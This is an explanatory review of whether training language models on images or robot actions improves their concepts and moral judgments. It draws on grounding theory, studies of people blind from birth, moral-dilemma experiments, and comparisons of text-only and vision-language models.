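# Does training on images or physical action make an AI's concepts and moral judgments more robust?

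## What is being asked and how it can be tested

Large language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Developers now train many of these models on images as well, and some on recordings of robots at work. Multimodal training means training on text together with another kind of data, and a vision-language model is a language model trained to take images as input. One hope is that multimodal training gives a model a better understanding of what words mean, and so makes its judgments more consistent and human-like. This hope draws on an old debate over whether words need grounding in perception.

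Someone might ask such a model whether a plum is rounder than a brick, or whether it is wrong to read a friend's diary without asking. Photographs are directly relevant to the first question because they show the shapes of objects, including facts people seldom write down, such as that bricks are not round. A photograph of somebody reading a diary shows a person, a notebook and perhaps a bedroom, but not whose notebook it is or whether the owner agreed. Pictures might still teach a model something relevant to the second question, such as how people look when they discover a betrayal, but it is much less obvious that this would change its moral judgment.

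"Round" is a perceptual concept because whether it applies depends mainly on what people can sense. "Cruel", "fair" and "harmful" are value-laden concepts because applying them involves an evaluation. A normative judgment is a verdict that something is right, wrong, acceptable or required. The border between perceptual and value-laden concepts is blurred because some concepts, which philosophers call thick, both evaluate and describe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* gives the example of "courageous", which praises a person and also describes them as willing to face risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* counts "cruel" as thick and "right" and "ought" as thin, meaning that they evaluate with little description. A picture can show much of what "cruel" describes, but it is hard to say what a picture of "ought" would be. If image training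 helps with moral vocabulary at all, it is more likely to help with thick words.

Value-laden words also tend to be abstract, which complicates any test. Psychologists ask people to rate words for concreteness, or how directly a word refers to something people can sense. In the most widely used English set, described in *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction*, at least 25 online workers rated each word from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). "Banana" averaged 5.0 and "glory" 1.45. Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*, traced English moral words over two centuries and found that words shift from concrete to abstract as they take on moral meaning. "Discrimination", for example, once referred to telling objects apart. So if image training improves a model's handling of "brick" but not "justice", the reason may be that "justice" is abstract rather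 than that it is value-laden. A fair test would include abstract words that carry no evaluation, such as "interval".

### How images and actions get into a model

Most developers have started from a finished language model, an approach that *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) calls late fusion. They add a separate network, the vision encoder, which turns each small patch of a picture into a list of numbers. A connecting network, the projector, converts each list into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the patches and the typed question as one sequence. In an extreme case, described in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained only the projector. It has 50 million weights (the adjustable numbers that a network learns) and connects an encoder of about 400 million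 weights to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion.

For its Llama models, Meta instead inserted cross-attention layers, extra layers through which the language model draws on the image data while processing text. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), one such layer follows every fourth layer of the original network, and in the largest version they add about 100 billion weights. *Llama 3.2* (2024) says that Meta trained the new layers and the encoder but left the language weights unchanged so that text-only abilities would stay intact.

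If developers freeze a language model's weights when adding vision, meaning they leave those weights unchanged, training on images affects only the parts that connect vision to the language model. Given a question without a picture, the frozen model should use the same weights as the original and give the same answer. It therefore cannot show that images improved a concept of cruelty for use in text. It can serve as a check on the testing procedure, since any difference from the original model's text-only answers needs another explanation.

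In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) asked seven vision-language models and their text-only originals simple questions such as "Is it true that a cat is an animal?" Most of the vision-language models scored about the same as their originals. The exception was the vision version of Llama 3.1, which scored differently from the original even though, by Meta's account, their language weights should be identical. Either the released weights changed at some other stage or the testing set-up differed between the two models. The gap remains unexplained, which is a reason not to conclude much from a small difference in any one pair.

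Lee and colleagues note that developers build most current vision-language models by updating the encoder and the language model together, rather than freezing the language model. This can change the model's answers to text-only prompts.

The alternative to late fusion is early fusion, where developers mix pictures and text from the start of training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a field-wide move towards early fusion, and *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) lists Kimi K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash among recent models whose base training included images. Liew and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of data, early fusion protects text performance while late fusion favours vision, and that late fusion's advantage shrinks as models grow. Early fusion makes the effect of training on images harder to study, because a model that had pictures from the start has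 no earlier text-only version to compare it with.

Embodied training uses data from acting in a real or simulated physical world. Developers usually train a vision-language model further on robot demonstrations to produce a vision-language-action model. At each step, this model takes an instruction, several camera images and a reading of the robot's own bodily state, and produces a short run of movements (*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, 2026). The training often damages the model's earlier reasoning, which *Actions as Language* (2025) attributes to how little robot data resemble web pages. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) describes the loss of vision-language abilities as large. Some teams avoid this loss by freezing the vision-language model and training only a small action module, but then the robot's experience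 cannot affect the text answers, which is the same limitation that frozen image models have.

### Representation, stability and agreement

"More robust concepts" can mean at least three things, and any one of them can easily change without the others. A model may represent a concept differently, so that its internal numbers for that concept are closer to those for some concepts and further from those for others. Its judgments may become more stable, changing less often when a question is reworded (the flip rate measures how often they change). Or its judgments may agree more closely with people's.

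Suppose 90 of 100 people say it is wrong to read a friend's diary, and a researcher asks two models the question in five different wordings. Model A answers "not wrong" all five times. Model B answers "wrong" four times and "not wrong" once. Model A is perfectly stable, but Model B is a much better guide to what these people think. If image training made Model B answer like Model A, its stability score would rise even though its answers had become worse.

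Matching people's answers is also different from organising the material as they do. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) compared the ratings that people and models gave to sentences, and separately compared how each arranged the sentences relative to one another. The study also split its human participants into two groups and measured how well the groups matched. This gives a ceiling for the models, since it makes little sense to expect a model to match people better than they match each other.

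Human ratings come from a particular group of people. For *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) asked 3,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform to rate how strongly English words involve each sense and body part. *Sensorimotor distance* adds that these raters were native English speakers. Averages can also hide disagreement. *Beyond concreteness* points out that raters agree on "table" and "freedom" but diverge on words such as "game", which some take as a physical activity and others as something more abstract. The choice of raters probably matters more on moral questions, since teenagers and their parents, for example, might well disagree about the privacy of a diary.

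### Trained on pictures, or shown one

"Adding vision" can refer to two different effects. The training effect is how training on images changes a model's answers when no image is present. The input effect is how a single model's answers change when it is shown an image.

*Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports both the training effect and the input effect for LLaVA, a vision-language model built on the text model Vicuna. On multiple-choice exam questions in plain text, Vicuna answered 53.87% correctly and LLaVA 39.77%, so the training effect was a loss of 14.1 points. The researchers then gave LLaVA the same questions, each with a helpful picture drawn by an image generator. Accuracy rose to 40.05%, an input effect of about 0.3 points.

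The frozen GLM-5.2 shows the opposite pattern. On MMMU-Pro, a test made of questions about pictures, Lee and colleagues measured a score of 42.3% without the pictures and 56.8% with them. This is an input effect of 14.5 points in a model whose training effect on text should be exactly zero. The score rose only because the model could see the pictures it was asked about, but someone who saw only the higher score might conclude that vision had improved the model's understanding.

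### Matched pairs and what they leave open

To measure the effect of training on images, researchers give the same text questions to a matched pair of models, a text-only model and the vision-language model built from it. Models from different companies differ in size, data, design and much else, so researchers could not attribute a gap between them to images. A matched pair removes most of those differences, but both versions must be public. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) looked for models with available weights from before and after visual training and found three families: Qwen-VL, Mistral with its vision version Pixtral, and LLaVA. The vision-language models in Qin and colleagues' seven pairs have between 7 and 11 billion weights, so results from pairs like these may not hold for the largest current systems.

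Even a well-matched pair of models differs in more than training on images. Visual training also adds text, in captions and questions about images, so a model may answer better about plums because it has processed more sentences about plums. Qin and colleagues checked whether their models had memorised answers, because their main test was built from GQA, a collection of questions about pictures on which three of their vision-language models had trained. When they gave the models the questions without the scene descriptions, accuracy fell to between 49% and 60%, where guessing gives 50%, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the models' success. The check does not rule out a more general benefit from the extra text.

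Later fine-tuning is a bigger problem for moral questions. Developers usually finish a model by training it on examples of good answers, and the two models in a pair may have had different amounts of this training. In Qin and colleagues' set, the vision-language model Molmo had instruction training, while its text-only counterpart, Qwen2, had none. Fine-tuning can raise agreement with people even without pictures. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites work in which training on some of the Lancaster ratings substantially improved models' ratings. If a developer adds examples about harm and fairness while making the vision version, their effect will look like a moral benefit of vision.

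A text-only comparison may instead understate what a vision-language model has learned, because a model that has nearly always had an image may do badly without one. Kim and colleagues replaced the pictures in a visual test with written descriptions, and LLaVA's accuracy fell from 88.29% to 72.30%. When they generated new pictures from those descriptions, it recovered to 84.36%. The new pictures could hold no reliable information beyond the descriptions, so much of the drop seems to come simply from not having a picture.

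Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a cleaner design in *More Than Seeing*. They trained pairs of models from scratch at six sizes, with the same settings and the same text in the same order. One model in each pair received real images, and the other received blank padding in the same positions. Both models had the same captions, so extra captions cannot explain a difference between their scores. Average scores on general language tests were nearly equal. On spatial problems posed only in text, the largest model trained with images scored 44.25%, and its counterpart without images scored 39.87%.

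This is the best control available, but it has limits. The largest model uses only 3 billion weights at a time, and it is unclear from the design whether a second training run would give the same gap. The padded twin was also trained on captions for pictures it never received, which may be slightly worse training than ordinary text. None of the benchmarks is devoted to moral judgment.

### Comparing concepts by their distances

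A model's scores on questions reveal little about how it represents a concept. Comparing the internals of two networks directly is difficult because they may have different numbers of units, and unit 500 in one has no counterpart in the other. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, avoids this problem by measuring the distances between representations within each network, then comparing those distances across networks. Kriegeskorte and Kievit's 2013 review *Representational geometry* emphasizes that this removes the need to match the parts of one system to the parts of another.

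Take three words: plum, cherry and brick. Inside a model each word corresponds to a list of numbers, and a researcher can compute how far apart any two lists are. With invented distances, a text-only model might give this table:

| | plum | cherry | brick |
|---|---|---|---|
| plum | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| cherry | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| brick | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 |

As *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* explains, such a table has zeros on the diagonal and the same values on both sides of it. Only the upper half carries information, which here means three distances. The next step is to set them beside the corresponding distances from another source, such as people's ratings of how different the things are (also invented):

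| Pair | People | Text-only model | Vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| plum–cherry | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| plum–brick | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| cherry–brick | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The usual measure is Spearman's correlation, which compares rank orders. People rank the pairs 1, 2, 3 from nearest to farthest, and the text-only model ranks them 1, 3, 2. The rank differences are 0, 1 and 1, their squares add up to 2, and the formula 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)) gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The vision-language model ranks the pairs in the same order as people, so it scores 1 even though its distances are all smaller than theirs.

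With three pairs, a perfect score could easily be luck. Qin and colleagues used samples of 100 words, which yield 4,950 pairs each, and compared every text-only model with its vision-language successor. The correlations ran from 0.95 to 0.99, so the overall arrangement of concepts had hardly changed. Yet most of the vision-language models did better than their predecessors on text questions that require knowledge of categories. A table of distances between isolated words may not show a change in how a model uses those words in context.

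### What would count as carry-over

Carry-over is a gain from image or action training that also appears on value-laden concepts. Measuring it takes two comparisons. A researcher subtracts the text-only model's score from its vision-language twin's score on value-laden items, does the same on perceptual items, and sets the two gains side by side. Here is the calculation with invented numbers, where each score is the share of items on which the model agrees with most raters:

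| | Perceptual items | Value-laden items |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | 70% | 80% |
| Vision-language model | 82% | 81% |
| Gain | 12 points | 1 point |

Almost all of the vision-language model's gain was on perception items. It also scored one point higher on moral items, so a headline could truthfully report that image training improved moral judgment, but if the test had 200 items of each kind, one point is only two questions.

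Gains of 12 points on perceptual items and 9 on moral items would look like carry-over, provided that scores on unrelated items, such as arithmetic or abstract words without moral content, had not also risen by 9 points. If they had, the model got better at answering questions in general. Starting scores also matter, because a text-only model that already agrees with raters on 97% of moral items can gain at most 3 points, however much it learns from pictures. If the moral score rises while the perceptual score stays flat, there is no perceptual gain to carry over, and the later fine-tuning is the first possible cause to check.

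## Why perception might help: theories of grounding and evidence from people

### Symbols defined by other symbols

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room and answering questions in Chinese, a language he did not know. He used a rulebook to look up which characters to send out in response to those that came in. His answers might satisfy a Chinese speaker outside, but he would understand none of the conversation. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules would not understand it either.

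The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave a second example in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Suppose you had to learn Chinese as your first language from nothing but a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Every entry would explain unknown characters with more unknown characters, so you would never reach anything you already understood. People who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, but they already have a first language and experience of the world. Harnad adds in a footnote that access to all of Chinese literature would not help. This point matters more now than in 1990, because the training data of a text-only language model resemble such a body of literature.

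In Harnad's solution, a person first forms internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina. These copies are enough to tell two horses apart, but they are too numerous and blend into one another too smoothly to settle what counts as a horse. So the person also learns to detect the features that separate horses from mules and everything else, and "horse" becomes the name for whatever has those features. Once "horse" and "stripes" both have this sensory basis, "zebra" can get its meaning from the description "horse & stripes", and someone who had never seen a zebra could then recognise one.

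Harnad does not discuss moral words, but inheritance makes his theory relevant to them. "Unfair" would need only a definition that leads, perhaps after many steps, to words with a sensory basis. "Cruel" seems a plausible candidate for such a definition, since people can witness some of what it describes, such as one person hurting another. "Ought" is much harder to define this way, because philosophers have argued for over a century about whether any purely descriptive definition is possible. The theory therefore suggests a clear benefit from perception for "round", a smaller one for "cruel" and a doubtful one for "ought".

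Harnad's argument, however, is about meaning, which he separates from performance. He writes that if symbols alone produce all the intelligent behaviour that AI developers want, there is no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to the machine. He suggested only that grounding might also improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision. So neither a perfect score from a text-only model nor a higher score from a vision-language model would settle whether his argument is right.

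In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a prediction that is easier to check: a system trained only on the form of language would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages of the people stranded there. The octopus can make small talk. But when a bear attacks one of the islanders and she asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it cannot help, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" to real bears and sticks.

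Some researchers still make versions of this argument. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) teaches that text is ungrounded and that the meaning of "chair" includes people's experience with chairs. Others accept that there is a problem but reject Harnad's solution. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that linking words to sensory representations solves neither his original problem nor the corresponding one for neural networks. If that is right, adding a camera to a language model does not by itself give its words meaning.

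### Whether thought needs senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) argues that a being could think without ever having been able to sense. He asks readers to imagine a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or mental images. It might start with simple sums and later prove that there are infinitely many primes. This seems coherent, so Chalmers takes it to be possible unless something in the nature of thought rules it out.

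Chalmers then considers the view that sensory experience makes up part of every concept, which would mean that thought requires senses. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and he reads the psychological evidence as showing that some human concepts depend on the senses and others do not. He likewise finds it plausible that some thought depends on the body or the environment, but not that all thought does. He calls his case a brisk overview rather than a decisive argument. He does not claim that language models think, only that their lack of senses does not show that they cannot.

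Chalmers accepts that a being without senses could not fully possess concepts such as "red", "loud" and "painful". If it had language, it could still use these words competently by relying on other speakers, as a person can talk about quarks without knowing much physics.

"Painful" is the most important word in that list for moral judgment, because "cruel" and "harmful" both have a lot to do with pain. Photographs show wounds and grimaces, which a model can also read about, but they don't convey what pain feels like. So if moral concepts are incomplete without sensory experience, image training may not provide the experience they lack.

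Chalmers also asks whether sensing improves performance on purely verbal tasks. It sometimes does in people, since visual imagery can help with mathematics. He expects no improvement in language models, provided the model is powerful enough and the text-only version gets the same information in writing. He cites as early evidence the similar scores that text-only and multimodal versions of GPT-4 got on law exams and other standardised tests. However, exams are a weak test of grounding because they mostly cover things people have written about at length.

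The condition about equal information is essential because, in practice, images contain facts that the accompanying text leaves out. In each of Wu and colleagues' pairs, only one model received the information that the pictures added to their captions, so its advantage on spatial problems is compatible with Chalmers's view. His view implies that image training should help most on subjects people write little about, such as the shapes of bricks, and less on moral judgments, because people write a lot about right and wrong.

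### How people represent concrete and abstract words

The psychologist Allan Paivio developed dual coding theory in the 1970s, partly to explain why people remember concrete words better than abstract ones. He proposed that the mind has connected verbal and imagery systems. "Brick" activates other words and also an image, whereas "interval" activates little except other words, so people have two ways of retrieving "brick" and only one of retrieving "interval". If the theory also applies to models, training on images should help with "brick" and make little difference to "interval" or "justice". The benefit would depend only on how concrete a word is, so an evaluative word should gain as much as any other equally concrete word.

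Lawrence Barsalou gave perception a larger role in his theory of perceptual symbol systems, a leading version of what psychologists call grounded cognition. He objected to the idea that the mind translates experience into arbitrary symbols, because it is unclear how the translation would work. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) calls this the transduction problem. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) summarises Barsalou's alternative, in which perception and thought share brain areas and representations. In this theory, a representation that forms when someone looks at a brick can later stand in for the brick in thought, and people combine such representations to think about new situations.

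Barsalou applied this to abstract concepts too. Thinking about fairness would involve partly re-creating situations in which people shared something or failed to, including how it felt to be there. Of all these theories, his gives the most reason to expect the benefits of training on images to carry over to moral concepts, since a large collection of pictures contains many scenes of sharing, helping and fighting. But the re-created situations also include feelings, and a photograph shows only their outward signs. As Chalmers notes, Barsalou allows that an AI system might have concepts with no sensory basis, so even his theory doesn't imply that a text-only model must do badly.

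A third group of theories starts from how people learn abstract words. Anna Borghi and her colleagues argue that people learn "justice" largely through explanation and discussion, because its instances have too little in common for pointing at them to teach the word. Other researchers, including Gabriella Vigliocco, emphasise emotion, since abstract words tend to carry more feeling than concrete ones. On these accounts, value-laden concepts depend on conversation, social life and feeling. Text contains far more arguments, complaints and apologies than pictures do, though images might help somewhat with words for emotions that show in the face.

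### What people born blind know about colour and animals

Colour is a useful test case because the same word is concrete for some people and abstract for others. *Consensus Paper*, a 2023 review of research on abstract concepts, points out that colour is only an abstract idea for a person born blind, who cannot touch, smell or taste it. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, thought such a person might learn to say marigolds are yellow while believing "yellow" was a texture.

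*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), from Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University, compared 20 people blind from birth with two sighted groups, of 20 and 35. In the main task, participants sorted cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The cards were in Braille for the blind group and in print for the sighted groups. The researchers calculated how often people in each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the groups' tables. This follows the same logic as representational similarity analysis.

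| Sorting task | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words (higher = easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The results suggest that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. If they did, they should know most about what is easiest to describe. Sighted people described the piles they had sorted by colour in a word or two and largely agreed on the labels, while their descriptions of shape were long and varied. Yet the blind group differed most from the sighted group on colour.

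Kim, Elli and Bedny conclude that blind people mostly work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Blind participants' mistakes support this. When asked what covers a hippo, half of them chose fur, a sensible guess for a mammal, while almost all sighted participants chose skin. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird, while 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot. This way of guessing fails for colour, which has little to do with kind (swans, sheep and polar bears are all white).

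The researchers acknowledge they cannot fully rule out another explanation, which is that blind people's good knowledge of shape may combine language with a great deal of physical experience. Blind people have felt round and long things, so descriptions of shape connect to something they have experienced, whereas descriptions of colour do not. Locke made much the same point. This limits what the study can show about language models, since a text-only model has no sense of touch.

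Colour avoids this difficulty because no other sense gives access to it, and later work found that blind people understand more about colour than the sorting task suggests. The National Eye Institute's *Blind people can’t see color but understand it the same way* (2021) describes a study in which blind and sighted people both understood that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. They also agreed about invented objects, for which nobody could have memorised the answers. In an example from The Brighter Side of News' *Blind people can’t see color but understand it the same way*, participants judged how likely it was that if one spiky gem the size of a hand was green, another would be too.

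*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) added a language model to the comparison. The researchers asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. In each pair, having many colours would help one object do its job, like the fairy tale book, but would be irrelevant or distracting in the other.

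Sighted people, blind people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects like the fairy tale book. Individual sighted people's estimates had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, which is the ceiling for the comparison. The correlation with sighted people's estimates was 0.59 for blind people and about 0.5 for GPT-4. Language evidently contains much of the relevant information, though not quite all.

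A stricter test used only the difference within each pair. GPT-4's answers correlated with blind people's (0.60), and blind people's with sighted people's (0.51), but the correlation between GPT-4 and sighted people was only 0.23, too low to distinguish from chance with 30 pairs. In their explanations, sighted people often mentioned books they owned, while blind people talked about what the makers wanted, such as using colours to grab a child's attention. GPT-4's explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", a phrase from sighted people's writing and not a report of experience. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model had anything like a causal understanding of why objects have colours or had only absorbed a great deal of text.

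People can also know a fact about colour without using it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Experience may therefore affect which facts matter to a concept, even when blind and sighted people both know the facts. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from early in life also think of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do.

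These studies suggest that language conveys why things are the way they are well, but conveys arbitrary details of appearance poorly. Moral concepts seem to belong mostly to the first kind of knowledge. Whether reading a friend's diary is wrong depends on ownership, consent and what the reader intended, and blind people reason well about intentions when they estimate how colourful a book is. None of these experiments involved moral judgments, so applying their results to morality is conjecture, but it is a reason not to expect much moral benefit from training on images.

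### Visual imagery and moral dilemmas

There is more direct evidence that perception affects people's moral judgments. Much of it comes from studies that use dilemmas in which someone can save several lives by sacrificing one, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Psychologists call rejecting the sacrifice a deontological judgment and accepting it a utilitarian one.

Elinor Amit and Joshua Greene reported three experiments in *You See, the Ends Don't Justify the Means* (2012). In the first, they used a visual and a verbal memory task to measure whether each participant thought relatively visually or verbally. The more visual thinkers made more deontological judgments, but this is a correlation, and they may differ from verbal thinkers in other ways. The second experiment gives stronger evidence that visual thinking contributes to these judgments. Participants who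 judged dilemmas while a second task interfered with their visual thinking made fewer deontological judgments than those with a verbal interfering task or none. The third indicated that people tend to visualise the harmful means, such as the man falling, more than the lives saved.

Greene's explanation, in WGBH's *Why Mental Pictures Can Sway Your Moral Judgment* (2012), is that people hear a description, picture the event and then respond emotionally to the picture. The participants produced the images themselves from words, so this resembles the training effect more than the input effect. For a vision-language model to do the same when answering a text question, it would have to form something like an image of the scene, and that image would have to influence its verdict as emotion influences a person's. Training on captioned photographs might plausibly lead the model to form such an image,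 but it is much less clear why it would give the image that influence.

### Acting in virtual reality

Experiments with virtual reality have found that people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save others in a simulated scene than when they read about the dilemma. This is the opposite of what we would expect if vivid images make people more deontological. In *Affective Basis of Judgment-Behavior Discrepancy in Virtual Experiences of Moral Dilemmas*, Indrajeet Patil and colleagues (2014) gave the same people dilemmas as text and as desktop simulations, in separate sessions. Many participants who rejected the sacrifice in text carried it out in the simulation, even though the simulated dilemmas were more emotionally arousing. The discrepancy also depended on which version came first. Kathryn Francis and colleagues (2016) found the same shift in *Virtual Morality*, which used a different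 group of people for each version.

These results show that a richer sensory presentation has no fixed effect on moral decisions. Interfering with imagery made people more willing to accept a sacrifice, and so did placing them in a visible three-dimensional scene. The second result does not show that seeing the scene made people more utilitarian, because participants in a simulation also act rather than give an opinion, and they know that nobody will really die.

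### Disgust and failed replications

Other experiments looked at smell, taste and dirt. In *Disgust as Embodied Moral Judgment* (2008), Simone Schnall and colleagues reported that a bad smell or a filthy room made some people's moral judgments harsher, even though the disgust was unrelated to the actions they were judging. The finding became a popular example of the body influencing moral thought.

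The claim that people judge wrongdoing more harshly when they feel disgust from an unrelated source has not held up well. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin (2015) combined 50 studies in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* and found a small average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. The estimate fell to −0.01 after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Eric Ghelfi and colleagues (2020) repeated a well-known experiment in which people who had drunk something bitter judged misdeeds more severely. Their replication, which had 1,137 participants across 11 studies compared with 57 in the original, did not reproduce the effect.

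The failure of the disgust studies is a reason for caution about Amit and Greene's results too. Their work comes from the same period, when small samples were common, and three experiments from one team are limited evidence. But imagery, unlike a bad smell, is relevant to the dilemma, so their results would not necessarily fail too.

### Whether a changed judgment is a better one

Even if all these effects were real, none would show that perception improves moral judgment. Disgust from a dirty desk would make judgments worse, because the desk has no bearing on what the accused person did. The effect of imagery is less clear. Picturing the man on the footbridge may remind people that he is a person who does not want to die, which matters. But the five people on the track do not want to die either, and people seem to picture them less. Philosophers disagree about which verdict is correct, so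 calling a shift towards one of them an improvement requires further argument.

Imagery could also make judgments less stable. The same act may be described as "pushing a man off a bridge", which is easy to picture, or as "causing one death to prevent five", which is not. Someone who responds strongly to mental pictures might reject the first and accept the second, while someone who attends only to the number of deaths would judge both the same way. If image training gave a model the human tendency to respond to mental pictures, it might answer more like people do and also have a higher flip rate.

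### Predictions for models

These theories make different predictions about a matched pair, and several comparisons could test them. One compares abstract words that have moral content, such as "justice", with abstract words that don't, such as "interval". Dual coding predicts that image training does little for either. Barsalou's theory allows for gains on both if the training pictures include the situations in which people use the words. A gain on "justice" alone would point to something particular to moral concepts, or to fine-tuning that happened to include moral examples.

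Thick moral words such as "cruel" and thin ones such as "ought" provide a second comparison. If concepts inherit their grounding as Harnad describes, training on images or physical action should help more with "cruel" than with "ought", and the benefit should shrink as more definitions are needed to connect a word to something visible. Borghi's account predicts little benefit for either word, and a larger one from more text about how people argue and explain themselves.

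A researcher could test Chalmers's view by replacing the pictures with very thorough written descriptions and training a text-only model on those. If it caught up with the vision-language model, the benefit of images would lie in the information they contain. If a gap remained even in models large enough to make good use of the descriptions, that would suggest that the visual format itself contributes something. The evidence from blind people suggests that the text-only model is more likely to catch up on questions about causes and purposes than on the fine details of how things look.

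The experiments on imagery suggest examining the direction of moral verdicts separately from their consistency. If pictures affect models as Amit and Greene think mental images affect people, image training should make a model more reluctant to accept sacrifices that are easy to visualise, but change its verdicts little on dilemmas that are hard to visualise. This could happen without lowering the flip rate.

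## How training on images changes what words mean to a model

Researchers can have a language model rate things on the same scales that psychologists give people, such as how pleasant a thing is or how strongly people experience it through smell, and compare the two sets of ratings. If image training changes what words mean to a model, its ratings should move closer to people's on scales that depend on sight, and perhaps on other scales too.

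### Ratings from models with and without vision

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for about 4,442 words on 18 scales in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Six scales cover the senses, including sensations from inside the body, and five cover actions with different parts of the body. The human ratings for these 11 came from the Lancaster norms. The other seven scales are valence (whether a word refers to something good or bad), arousal (whether it is exciting or calming), dominance (how much control the word makes people feel), size, association with men or women, concreteness, and imageability (how easily people can picture the thing). The ratings for these came from 829 people at the University of Glasgow, whose average age was under 22.

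The study compared two models trained only on text, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, with two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Gemini. All four received only written questions, so any benefit from images would have to come from training. The models got almost the same instructions as the human raters. But when the researchers asked how much they experienced a word through the senses, the models replied that they had no body, so the final version asked how much human beings experience it. The ratings are therefore predictions about people, which a model could in principle learn to make from text alone.

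All four models agreed with people better on the seven Glasgow dimensions than on the senses or the body. Xu and colleagues also tested, for each model and dimension, whether the model agreed with individual people at least as well as people agreed with each other. The models passed 16 of 28 tests on the Glasgow dimensions, 4 of 24 on the senses, and 2 of 20 on the body. GPT-4 was the only model to pass any of the tests on the senses or the body.

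Here are the correlations with average human ratings for four of the Glasgow dimensions. The last column shows how well the Glasgow ratings correlate with those of a different group of people, which gives a rough ceiling:

| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Dominance | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Arousal | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

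Valence is the closest of the 18 dimensions to a moral concept. GPT-3.5 had already learned from text which words refer to good and bad things, about as well as one group of people's ratings predict another's, so it had almost no room to improve. This test could not have detected much of a benefit from images, so a gain of 0.03 does not show that they are useless for learning about good and bad. Dominance had slightly more room to improve and still hardly changed.

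Google's models had more room to improve on valence, and their correlation with human ratings did rise, from 0.78 for PaLM to 0.87 for Gemini. But PaLM's ratings were inconsistent. When Xu and colleagues repeated the valence test with a second set of human ratings, PaLM's ratings correlated with people's at only 0.44 and with its own earlier ratings at 0.42. It also failed to return sensory ratings for almost half the words. Gemini's higher correlation could simply mean that it follows rating instructions more reliably.

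### How closely the gains follow vision

If images caused the gains, the gains should be largest on dimensions closely related to vision. To test this, Xu and colleagues first correlated people's ratings on each dimension with their visual ratings, ignoring the sign. The correlation was strong for imageability (0.69) and concreteness (0.62), and almost zero for taste (0.01).

They then calculated how much closer GPT-4 was to people than GPT-3.5 on each dimension. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 is harder to achieve than one from 0.50 to 0.53, so they converted each correlation r with the Fisher transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), which stretches differences near 1. On this scale, GPT-4's gain is 0.19 for valence and 0.77 for concreteness. They then fitted a straight line across the 18 dimensions to predict each one's gain from its tie to vision.

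For the OpenAI pair, the slope was 0.99, and the line accounted for 70% of the variation in gains (R² = 0.70). For the Google pair, the slope was 0.43 and R² was 0.26. The 95% confidence interval for that slope ran from 0.04 to 0.82, so the true relationship could be very weak. Xu and colleagues conclude that visual input was a major factor in GPT-4's improvement. They also suggest that knowledge spread from sight to related dimensions, because the newer models also improved on touch.

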